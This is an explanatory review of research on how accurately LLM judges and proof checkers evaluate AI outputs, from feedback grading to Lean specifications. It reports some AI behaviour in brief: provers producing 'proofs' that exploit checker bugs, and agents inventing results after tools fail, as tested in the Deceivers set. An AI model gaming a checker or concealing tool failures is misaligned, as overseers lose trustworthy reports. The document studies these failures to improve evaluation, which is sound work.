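When a judge accepts or rejects single items, its most dangerous error is accepting too many wrong ones. To detect this, the tester needs reference labels for a set with enough wrong items, and needs to calculate the false acceptance rate separately from the false rejection rate.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 automatic judges in *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts marked each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this pattern agreeableness.

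The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. In a batch of 1,000 comments, 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 907 times, while a program that accepted every comment would be right 925 times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, but wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid ones. It wrote excellent feedback itself, so a model that does a task well may still judge it poorly.

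Judges show the same tendency on other tasks. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four judges with their default settings accepted between 18% and 55% of wrong answers to factual questions. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. These ratios depend partly on how many tasks the agents failed, but the typical error was accepting an unfinished task as a success. An unfinished task is an omission, like the missing bleomycin history in the pre-surgery clinic.

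A judge's errors can depend on whether it has a reference answer. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on an incomplete reference give low scores to correct answers missing from it. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had the official answer to each legal question and was strict. It agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, but from the published counts, its false rejection rate was 15% and its false acceptance rate about 3%. It tended to reject answers that were correct but not specific enough.

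The best recent evidence in favour of judges also comes from a test with reference answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade answers to 600 difficult questions. Using three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort with each model made 60 versions of the judge. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was right 92.7%. Less reasoning effort made no difference.

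However, their mix of false acceptances and false rejections differed greatly. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors were false acceptances, and with a long, detailed prompt only 52% were. On a subset of 124 questions where at least 90% but not all of the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. A clinic that chose between these two models on accuracy alone could easily pick Gemini, whose errors would let bad answers reach patients.

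The 96.5% may also be too high. For 553 of the 600 questions, the researchers treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judges as the correct label. If nearly all the judges accepted the same wrong answer, the researchers counted them as right.

### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it returns the same verdict whenever it sees the same item, and valid if its verdicts track the quality the tester wants to measure. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless, because its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the answers.

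Qwen 3 8B came close to this in Norman and colleagues' study. The team ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on both benchmarks, scoring 0.992 and 0.979, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. Yet on JudgeBench it changed 37% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and it matched the correct label only 64.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers.

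A good result on one benchmark did not guarantee a good result on another, either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend five steps before anyone uses a judge:

1. Report agreement corrected for chance.
2. Run comparisons in both orders.
3. Repeat them at least three times.
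4. Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is low before calling the judge reliable.

These are sensible minimum checks for comparing chatbots, but none measures performance on the clinic's own task. The team also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, which might have performed better with full reasoning.

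A judge can also give the same verdict every time but for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) asked four judges whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each judge assessed each text 90 times, giving a verdict and a justification. To measure how stable the justifications were, Shergadwala extracted the central number, quotation or claim from each, grouped those that meant the same, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

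The verdicts agreed in more than 99% of runs. For a rule limiting reviews to 200 words, the justifications agreed in only 19%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another and pass the text both times. That verdict could well be correct, but the count is not evidence for it, and the same miscounting could pass a text slightly over the limit. When the judge had to find particular items in the text, such as project examples, the justifications agreed in more than 90% of runs.

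Low agreement is less worrying for matters of style. When judges assessed whether a career statement was action-oriented, their justifications agreed in only 35% of runs, but a text may contain several energetic verbs, and two careful people might quote different ones. Shergadwala advises using ordinary software to check anything it can, such as a word limit.

Sometimes the model gives the right verdict but the program that reads it records the wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched the judge's reply for the word "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every wrong answer as right. The researchers had read some of a very small model's mistakes themselves, so they noticed the bug when all 190 of its answers were marked correct. They might have missed it if the score had been more plausible.

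### Expert fields

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a fictional case. The paper compared the official examining committee's marks with those of a GPT-4o judge, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

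| Candidate | Committee: substance (of 90) | Judge: substance | Committee: language (of 10) | Judge: language | Committee: total | Judge: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three candidates, and the judge passed them all comfortably. The two sets of scores were fairly close on language, but for the use of legal provisions the committee gave every candidate 0 points and the judge gave each 28. The judge also barely distinguished between the scripts, placing Bielik, a small Polish model whose script the committee found unintelligible in places, only 5 points behind the winner. Some of the scripts looked professional at first glance, even to the committee, but cited provisions that did not apply or did not exist.

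Three scripts and one judge model from 2024 are too few to estimate how often this happens. The committee also knew the candidates were AI systems, which may have made it stricter, though its members denied this. Still, a gap of 51 to 77 points is hard to explain by strictness alone.

The exam also shows the limits of giving a judge the right answer. A reference solution helped GPT-4 greatly in judging the maths answers in Zheng and colleagues' early study, and the judge in *Beyond Case Law* rarely accepted a wrong legal answer when it had the official one. Those judges mostly had to compare two results, whereas the exam judge had to follow a long argument and notice that its legal basis was missing. That task is closer to reviewing a safety case.

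How often automatic judges agree with experts varies by field and by task. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time. The judge that assessed answers to surgical patients agreed with physicians on 93.1% of its classifications.

### Why voting helps little when errors are shared

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to take the majority vote of several judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

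It is a strong assumption that judges' errors are independent. If a specification for a sorting program doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements, and one judge misses the gap, others probably will too. Error correlation, written ρ, measures the extent to which judges are wrong on the same items.

Yang and colleagues describe this by giving each item its own probability *q* that a judge gets it right. The average of *q* over all items is *p*, the accuracy of a single judge. If ρ is close to 0, *q* is about the same for every item. If ρ is close to 1, *q* is nearly 0 or nearly 1, so the judges are all right on some items and all wrong on others, and extra votes add nothing. In mathematical terms, *q* follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters:

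> α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

The number of judges that are right on an item then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. For *K* judges, the probability that exactly *k* are right is

> P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *K* − *k* + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *K*, and B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes. Adding up P(*k*) for every *k* larger than *K*/2 gives the accuracy of the majority. For three judges, the two terms simplify to

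> P(3) = α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)]
>
> P(2) = 3α(α + 1)β / [*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)]

With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, *s* is 0.429, α is 0.343 and β is 0.086. P(3) is then 0.725 and P(2) is 0.080, so the majority of three judges is right about 80.5% of the time, half a percentage point more than a single judge.

| Judges that are right | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
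| All three | 51.2% | 72.5% |
| Two | 38.4% | 8.0% |
| One | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| None | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| **Majority right** | **89.6%** | **80.5%** |

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. A unanimous verdict from these three judges would be wrong about 1.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 15% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.7.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic when one model is asked several times. Yang and colleagues measured 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models on LLMBar, and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The formula for independent votes was typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points from the panels' real accuracy, while the corrected formula was typically off by less than 1.

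Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven model families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into an effective number of independent votes:

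> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

On the main dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and people also tend to disagree with the majority on the same ones. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

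Changing the voting rule can reduce leniency. A simple majority of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When any four judges could veto a comment, the panel caught more of the invalid comments, but still only 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

Panels do work when the judges' errors differ. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how positive or toxic a sentence was, some models tended to score too high and others too low. Averaging the scores of three judges reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. An organisation can find out whether its own judges' errors differ only by measuring them against reference labels.

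### What stronger models fix

Stronger models show less position bias, at 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Padding also affects their verdicts less, and they are better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, agreement with the correct labels rose from 66.7% for GPT-4o to 81.2% for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same two models scored 83.2% and 83.6%, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have seen almost no improvement.

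Leniency has been harder to eliminate. The best judges in *OSReward* are less lenient than the rest, but leniency is still their main type of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that recent models with similar accuracy differ greatly in the direction of their errors. Judges also still share errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective number of votes fell slightly, to 1.93, because the better judges tended to fail on the same hard items. It is not yet known whether newer models would mark the Polish exam more like the committee or give more consistent reasons for their word counts.

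Upgrading a judge does not always improve it. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one up in its family on three datasets, for 18 comparisons in total. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two statistically reliable gains, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next. The MiniMax releases, which showed no reliable gains, may be too close together to reveal slower progress, but an organisation that replaces its judge with the next version cannot assume the new one is better.

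If a score changes after such a replacement, the new judge may be more accurate, or biased differently, or simply harder for the surrounding software to read. Yang and colleagues therefore list what a report on a judge must contain for readers to tell these explanations apart:

| Possible problem | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| The judges did not grade the same items | The number of valid items, the number with readable verdicts, and how ties were handled |
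| The software misread verdicts | The share it read successfully, and what it did with the rest |
| Position or length affected verdicts | Results with the answers swapped and with padding added |
| Panel members shared errors | The error correlation as well as the number of judges |
| A debate between judges changed the result | The raw replies, whether the software could read them, and the verdict after each round |
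| The difference could be chance | Tests on the same items, corrected for the number of comparisons, with margins of error |

One of the researchers' own experiments shows why the raw replies matter. They let pairs of judges debate, and the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it did not count how often this happened. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from the debate.

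## What is left to judge once a proof checker is in place

A proof checker follows fixed rules, so it avoids the errors that LLM judges share. But it checks only one part of the process of turning a requirement into a working program, and someone has to judge the rest.

### From requirement to checked proof

Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker of that name, gives a good example to follow through the whole process. An AI system rewrote zlib, a compression library, in the Lean language, passed its test suite and proved a theorem about it:

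> For all *data* no larger than the output limit, decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

The informal requirement is roughly that files should get smaller and come back unchanged. The theorem covers only whether they come back unchanged, so a program that left every file as it was would also satisfy it, although that program would presumably fail the test suite. The theorem also covers only files that this compressor produced, so it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file. The proof is valid despite these gaps. Whether they matter depends on what users rely on, which the checker cannot determine.

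Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman describe five similar steps for mathematical problems in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Adapted to software, the steps look like this:

| Step | What a machine settles | What needs judgment | What an undetected error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Almost nothing | Whether it is correct, complete and clear | Every later step carries out the wrong wish |
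| Formal specification | Whether it is well formed, and sometimes whether it contradicts itself | Whether it is faithful to the requirement | The checker accepts a proof of something else |
| Program and proof | Nothing yet | Nothing, if only correctness matters | It costs time, because the checker rejects an invalid proof |
| Proof check | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and from which axioms (statements accepted without proof) | Which axioms and which checking software to trust | A false statement counts as proved |
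| Use | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether the theorem covers what users rely on, and whether the surrounding software is sound | The program fails in a way that no proof ruled out |

A problem's English text can contain errors before anyone formalizes it. ProverBench, a collection of 325 formal mathematics problems, includes one whose English text gives an equation's solution with two variables swapped, so even a faithful formal translation of that text would be false.

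The proof check can also go wrong, though according to the newsletter Computer Things this is much rarer than any other way verified code fails. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem look as if Lean had checked it. AI systems rewarded for accepted proofs may stumble on such loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on an earlier Lean bug.

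Mechanical checks can address much of this risk. Lean has several independently written kernels, the small core programs that check proofs, so a bug in one need not affect the others. A benchmark can also re-check a proof against its own copy of the theorem and allow only certain axioms, so that the prover cannot change the statement or assume what it was supposed to prove. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, one benchmark did this with a proof of the Odd Order Theorem, a major result in algebra.

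Verified programs can still fail in use. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described attacking a verified version of zlib with large numbers of unusual inputs. The attack found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One could stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that the proofs assume is correct.

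The checker accepts a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement, as with the sorting program that returned an empty list. The program then gets the label "verified", which most people will take to mean that it does what they asked for. An aircraft maker that dropped some tests because of such a proof could be worse off than one that had proved nothing and kept the tests.

### Miranda's case against grading proofs

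If the checker handles proofs, it may be a waste of effort to train and test LLM judges on them. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues this in four steps:

1. People turn to LLM judges because no human can check a long argument line by line. A proof checker can do so once the argument is formal.
2. The hard part of making it formal is the statement. With a faithful formal statement in hand, finding the proof is a manageable job for an AI agent.
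3. The checker then verifies the proof, and its verdict does not depend on how anyone trained a model. A panel of judges can agree and still be wrong.
4. The only job left for a judge is to decide whether the formal statement is what people meant, since no mechanical procedure can settle that.

Miranda is responding to *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well LLM judges grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of those the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, which the team calls its strongest judge, accepted 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

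DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but this was partly because its wrong rejections offset some of its wrong acceptances. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, it would wrongly accept about 128 and wrongly reject about 83.

A stricter marking guide did little to change GPT-5.2 Pro's grading. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 with the ordinary guide and 0.67 with the strict one. The experts had used only the ordinary guide, so the comparison doesn't rule out that better instructions could help.

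Gonzalez and colleagues graded informal proofs because formalising them takes so much work that it limits the size of a benchmark. They also argue that without a reliable internal critic, an AI system doing mathematics on its own will learn to produce persuasive mistakes. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, see the lack of a dependable grader as a critical gap and work on judges that score proofs from 0 to 7.

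The argument that formalisation takes too much work is getting weaker. Anthropic has now formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits. Nobody is going to review all of that, but the theorem's statement fits on one line, so the example suits Miranda's argument well. The argument about internal critics holds up better. An idea may be worth pursuing long before anyone can formalise it. A teacher also wants to know whether a student's own argument works, and a formal proof of the same theorem by another route would not show that.

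For deciding whether to rely on a finished result, though, Miranda's division of labour is convincing wherever a formal proof is practical. It does not help with arguments that nobody knows how to formalise, which include large parts of a typical safety case. And the specification of a real program may be much longer than a single line, so it can be hard to judge too.

Some people would keep automatic judges away from the statement as well. Johan Commelin wrote in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that people should still "do the statement by hand" even if AI does the proofs. He was discussing how to state another huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups.

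### Mistakes in human-written specifications

Writing specifications by hand does not make them reliable. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong.

The study used three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. For each task, an agent wrote its own specification from the English description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. It had to report one of four outcomes: a finished proof, a failure, an error in one of the specifications, or two different but defensible readings of the description. For the last two, it had to support its claim with an argument or a counterexample.

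The researchers used fixed rules to combine the reports from the Claude agent's runs into one list, and inspected them by hand. The other two agents, whose reports were not used for the list, also identified the reference as faulty in nearly all the same cases. The researchers then sent their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted every one. The true number of faulty references could be higher than 80, because the team reviewed only the problems that the audit had reported.

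Some references simply described the wrong task. One required decryption instead of encryption, and another the smallest prime number instead of the largest. More often, in 48 of the 80, the writer had tripped over the Lean language. The most common slip was to write "and" where "if … then" was needed. Suppose a program should return the remainder after division by *p*:

> Intended: if *p* > 0, then the output is the remainder.
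>
> Written: *p* > 0, and the output is the remainder.

When *p* is 0, the intended version requires nothing, but the written version requires 0 to be greater than 0, so even a correct program will fail.

A reference that is too weak lets wrong programs through. In one CLEVER task, a program that always answered YES would have passed. Trying to prove a program correct often did not expose such faults. The Claude agent completed proofs for 34 of the tasks with flawed references, the GPT-5.4 agent for 33 and the Kimi agent for 24. The agents could see the reference while writing the program, so they could fit the program to it.

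Proof attempts were most likely to miss flaws that weakened the reference specification. The Claude agent completed proofs for 13 of the 17 tasks whose flaw appeared to weaken the specification, but for only 21 of the 64 other flawed tasks. Attempting a proof is therefore a reasonable way to find specifications that are impossible to satisfy, but a poor way to find ones that are too weak.

Mathematical benchmarks have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, including 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms. More than half of the certified faults are in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Still, the faults show that a formula can look right to a mathematician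 and mean something else in Lean. With natural numbers, for instance, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0.

One problem, since corrected, was about an endless word made of the letters *a* and *b* that repeats every *N* letters and no sooner. The formal version ruled out repetition after *N*′ letters for every *N*′ smaller than *N*. That included *N*′ = 0, but every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters. No word could meet the assumptions, so the specification was vacuous and the theorem had a trivial proof.

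Faults like these can raise or lower a prover's score. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with certified faults, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved 3 and the other 2. Other faults make a problem too easy. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

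### When a requirement has several readings

Correcting all 80 references would not fully repair CLEVER, because the benchmark accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Suppose the description asks for the positive numbers in a list. One reader might require them in their original order, while another might allow any order. For the input [3, −1, 2], the first reading allows only [3, 2], and the second also allows [2, 3]. Both readings are defensible, but they are not equivalent, so no proof can exist, and a specification that follows one reading gets no credit if the reference follows the other.

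Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks where the reference was sound but every specification from the Claude agent followed a different reading or failed for another reason. In two of these tasks, the question was whether the output had to keep the input's order. They then asked the agent to write out all the admissible readings of the tasks it had not yet matched. Among the 80 tasks with sound references, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65.

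The Claude agent wrote specifications that seemed valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, but only 67 had a proof of equivalence. The 159 figure is based on the agent's own verdicts, with some inspection by the researchers, and the CLEVER team did not review it. Even so, much of the gap clearly comes from the benchmark.

The equivalence test can also accept specifications that it should reject. To pass, a specification *P* and a reference *Q* must satisfy this statement:

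> For every program *f*: *f* meets *P* on all inputs if and only if *f* meets *Q* on all inputs.

If specifications *P* and *Q* each demand something impossible on at least one input, no program meets either. The statement "a program meets *P* if and only if it meets *Q*" is then true for every program because both sides are false, even if *P* is about sorting and *Q* is about encryption. The Claude agent proved two empty equivalences of this kind. Mechanical tests can catch them, for example by requiring, for each specification, a program that meets it.

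For the ambiguous tasks, Sosso and colleagues suggest settling the meaning before scoring, perhaps with a judge that lists the possible readings and narrows them to one. An organisation developing its own software can more simply ask whoever wrote the requirement, so a judge that flagged the ambiguity would be useful there even if it could not resolve it.

### Letting a solver make the final decision

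Some researchers hope to make judges more reliable by giving part of their work to formal tools. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, built such a system to judge records of what AI agents did, such as booking a trip for a user. It works in four steps:

1. The system breaks the user's request into small questions of fact.
2. Ordinary software reads facts such as prices and dates from the record, and an LLM answers the remaining questions.
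3. An LLM writes the requirements as constraints in Dafny, a language for verified programs.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out mechanically whether constraints hold, checks the facts against them.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge model. These are its average accuracies over seven agents, calculated from the published scores:

| Test set | What the judge must detect | Plain LLM judge | LLM judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
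|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken constraints in orders and bookings | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Invented results after a tool has failed | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge improves on LLM judges by an average of 16.6%. On the first two test sets, however, the reference labels came from language models, including Claude Opus 4.5. FormalJudge matched those labels more often than the plain LLM judge did, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts.

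On Deceivers, the labels came from the design of the experiment. The team broke the agent's tools and expected deception if the agent still gave a substantial answer without mentioning the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas is almost the same rule: a tool had an error, the answer was substantial, and the agent disclosed nothing. The plain judge had to decide whether the agent was "honest or deceptive" without such a definition, so part of the large gain probably comes from having one. The result is still useful to an organisation that can write down exactly what it wants to forbid.

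The solver does not check whether the constraints are faithful to the user's request, and its answer is equally certain either way. In the FormalJudge paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris and adds, "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. FormalJudge translates the rule as "check-in ≥ arrival", and the solver correctly reports a violation. But the same constraint would accept a hotel from 17 March, which would leave the traveller without a room on the first night. A faithful translation would be "check-in = arrival".

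Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the LLM's work in breaking down the request or reading facts from the record. A wrong fact can be as harmful as a wrong constraint. The risk may grow when an agent uses the results to revise its work. In one experiment, three rounds of this feedback raised Claude Opus 4.5's safety score from 70.7% to 99.8%. But an agent that revises until every constraint passes will also adapt to the faulty ones.

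### Correct proofs and good proofs

People may also want a judge for proofs that the checker has already accepted. The reviewers of Mathlib, Lean's largest mathematical library, send back valid proofs that are badly organised or duplicate something already in the library. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could help. The judges could search the library, and they scored each proof on its use of existing results, its use of automation, its structure, the quality of its statement and its fit with Mathlib's conventions. A statement counted as good if it was general enough to reuse, and there was no separate requirement that it match the intended theorem.

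Caldwell took 218 contributions that reviewers had sent back and later accepted in revised form. Each judge scored the two versions separately, with no indication that the other existed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of cases, and the weakest of the six judges did so in 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the original proof reconstructed a result that was already in Mathlib, and the judge found the existing result and marked the proof down for duplicating it.

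When Caldwell repeated a run on the same proofs, between a fifth and nearly half of the judges' verdicts changed. This may be tolerable for questions of style, because a clumsy proof that gets into the library is still correct and someone can tidy it up later. But a judge of faithfulness that was this inconsistent could approve an unfaithful specification simply because somebody ran it twice.

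## How accurate judges are on formal specifications

To measure how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects a formal specification, researchers need reference labels that do not depend on the judge. Some have taken these labels from test cases and others from experts. Both kinds of label contain mistakes, which affect the measured accuracy.

### Test cases as the reference

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The agents wrote them in Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. One part of each specification defines the valid inputs, and another defines the correct outputs for each input.

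Specifications are logical statements and normally cannot be run. The team therefore extended a Verus feature that converts them into program code, so a computer could check whether a specification accepts a particular input or output. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the test set and rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

Codeforces has many realistic wrong outputs, which are otherwise hard to find. Contestants can try to break one another's programs with tricky inputs called hacks, and a successful hack produces a wrong output from a real program. On average, each problem in the benchmark has 78 correct and 55 wrong outputs, and 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs.

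GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, then judged its own specifications. It received each specification with the problem and a few of the contest's tests, and classified it as correct or incorrect. The team left out 54 specifications that Verus could not compile. Of the remaining 527, 336 passed the tests and 191 failed. The judge accepted 310 of those that passed and 49 of those that failed, so its false rejection rate was 7.7% and its false acceptance rate was 25.7%.

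One of the model's faulty specifications was for a problem about splitting a range of whole numbers into pairs. The two numbers in each pair must have no common divisor larger than 1. In words, the model's mistake was this:

The intended property is that no whole number larger than 1 divides both numbers in a pair, but the written specification requires only that the numbers are not both even.

For the numbers from 1 to 8, a program could return the pairs (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 8). No pair consists of two even numbers, so the written condition holds, but 3 divides both 3 and 6. Only a wrong answer can reveal this fault, because every correct answer also meets the weaker written condition. Two wrong answers in the benchmark revealed it.

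A failed test is strong evidence that a specification is faulty, but a faulty specification can still pass because tests cover only some inputs. Some of the judge's 310 apparently correct acceptances may therefore be mistakes, and some of its 26 apparent false rejections may be correct.

The labels also depend heavily on the kinds of test used. When the team used only valid inputs and correct outputs, 76.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed. After they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, only 57.8% did. Without those added tests, nearly a fifth of all the specifications would have been wrongly labelled sound. Adding more tests of the same kinds changed little after the first 25 to 50 of each, which suggests that the benchmark catches most of the faults such tests can catch. However, the wrong outputs come from contestants' programming mistakes, and people or models may make different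 mistakes in specifications.

### Experts as the reference

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied Lean translations of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Their combined judge accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To test this judge, they took 60 randomly chosen statements as translated by Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics. Three reviewers, two of them from the research team, graded the translations without seeing the judges' grades. One translation was missing. On the other 59, the combined judge agreed with most reviewers 54 times, or 91.5%.

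A majority of the reviewers considered 47 translations faithful and 12 unfaithful. The judge rejected 3 of the 47 and accepted 2 of the 12, which gives a false rejection rate of 6% and a false acceptance rate of 17%. But 6 of the 12 unfaithful translations did not compile, so Lean ruled them out. The language models missed 2 of the 6 that only they could catch. With so few cases, the true share they miss could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

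Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge rarely accepts an unfaithful translation, because 44 of the 46 Aristotle translations it accepted were faithful. This is reassuring for users of Aristotle, but the proportion is high partly because Aristotle made few mistakes. The same judge would let more errors through if a less accurate system wrote the translations. The second model, Gemini, added little protection, since it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems in the study.

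The experts also disagreed with one another. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the translations, and one reviewer considered 36 of 58 faithful while another considered 51 of 59 faithful. One exercise shows why this work is difficult. The task is to prove that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In textbook mathematics, some matrices have no inverse, but Lean defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. In Lean, a set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity matrix, so the translation is false even though it matches the exercise almost word for word. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

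A much larger set of expert labels comes from *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean and revises its own drafts. Its test for judges, ConsistencyCheck, contains 859 formal statements from two benchmarks, miniF2F and ProofNet. Two experts compared each statement with the English original, and a third settled disagreements. The experts found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. One statement had 11 in place of the square root of 11, and "less than 80" in place of "at most 80".

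The seven judges tested were right between 77.2% and 85.8% of the time. The paper does not give their false acceptance rates, but the published figures are enough to estimate them. For GPT-5, the figures imply that about 637 of every 1,000 statements were faithful. GPT-5 accepted 82.9% of these, or 528. Since 88.9% of its acceptances were right, it must have accepted 594 statements in total, including 66 of the 363 unfaithful ones. Its false acceptance rate was therefore about 18%, and its false rejection rate about 17%.

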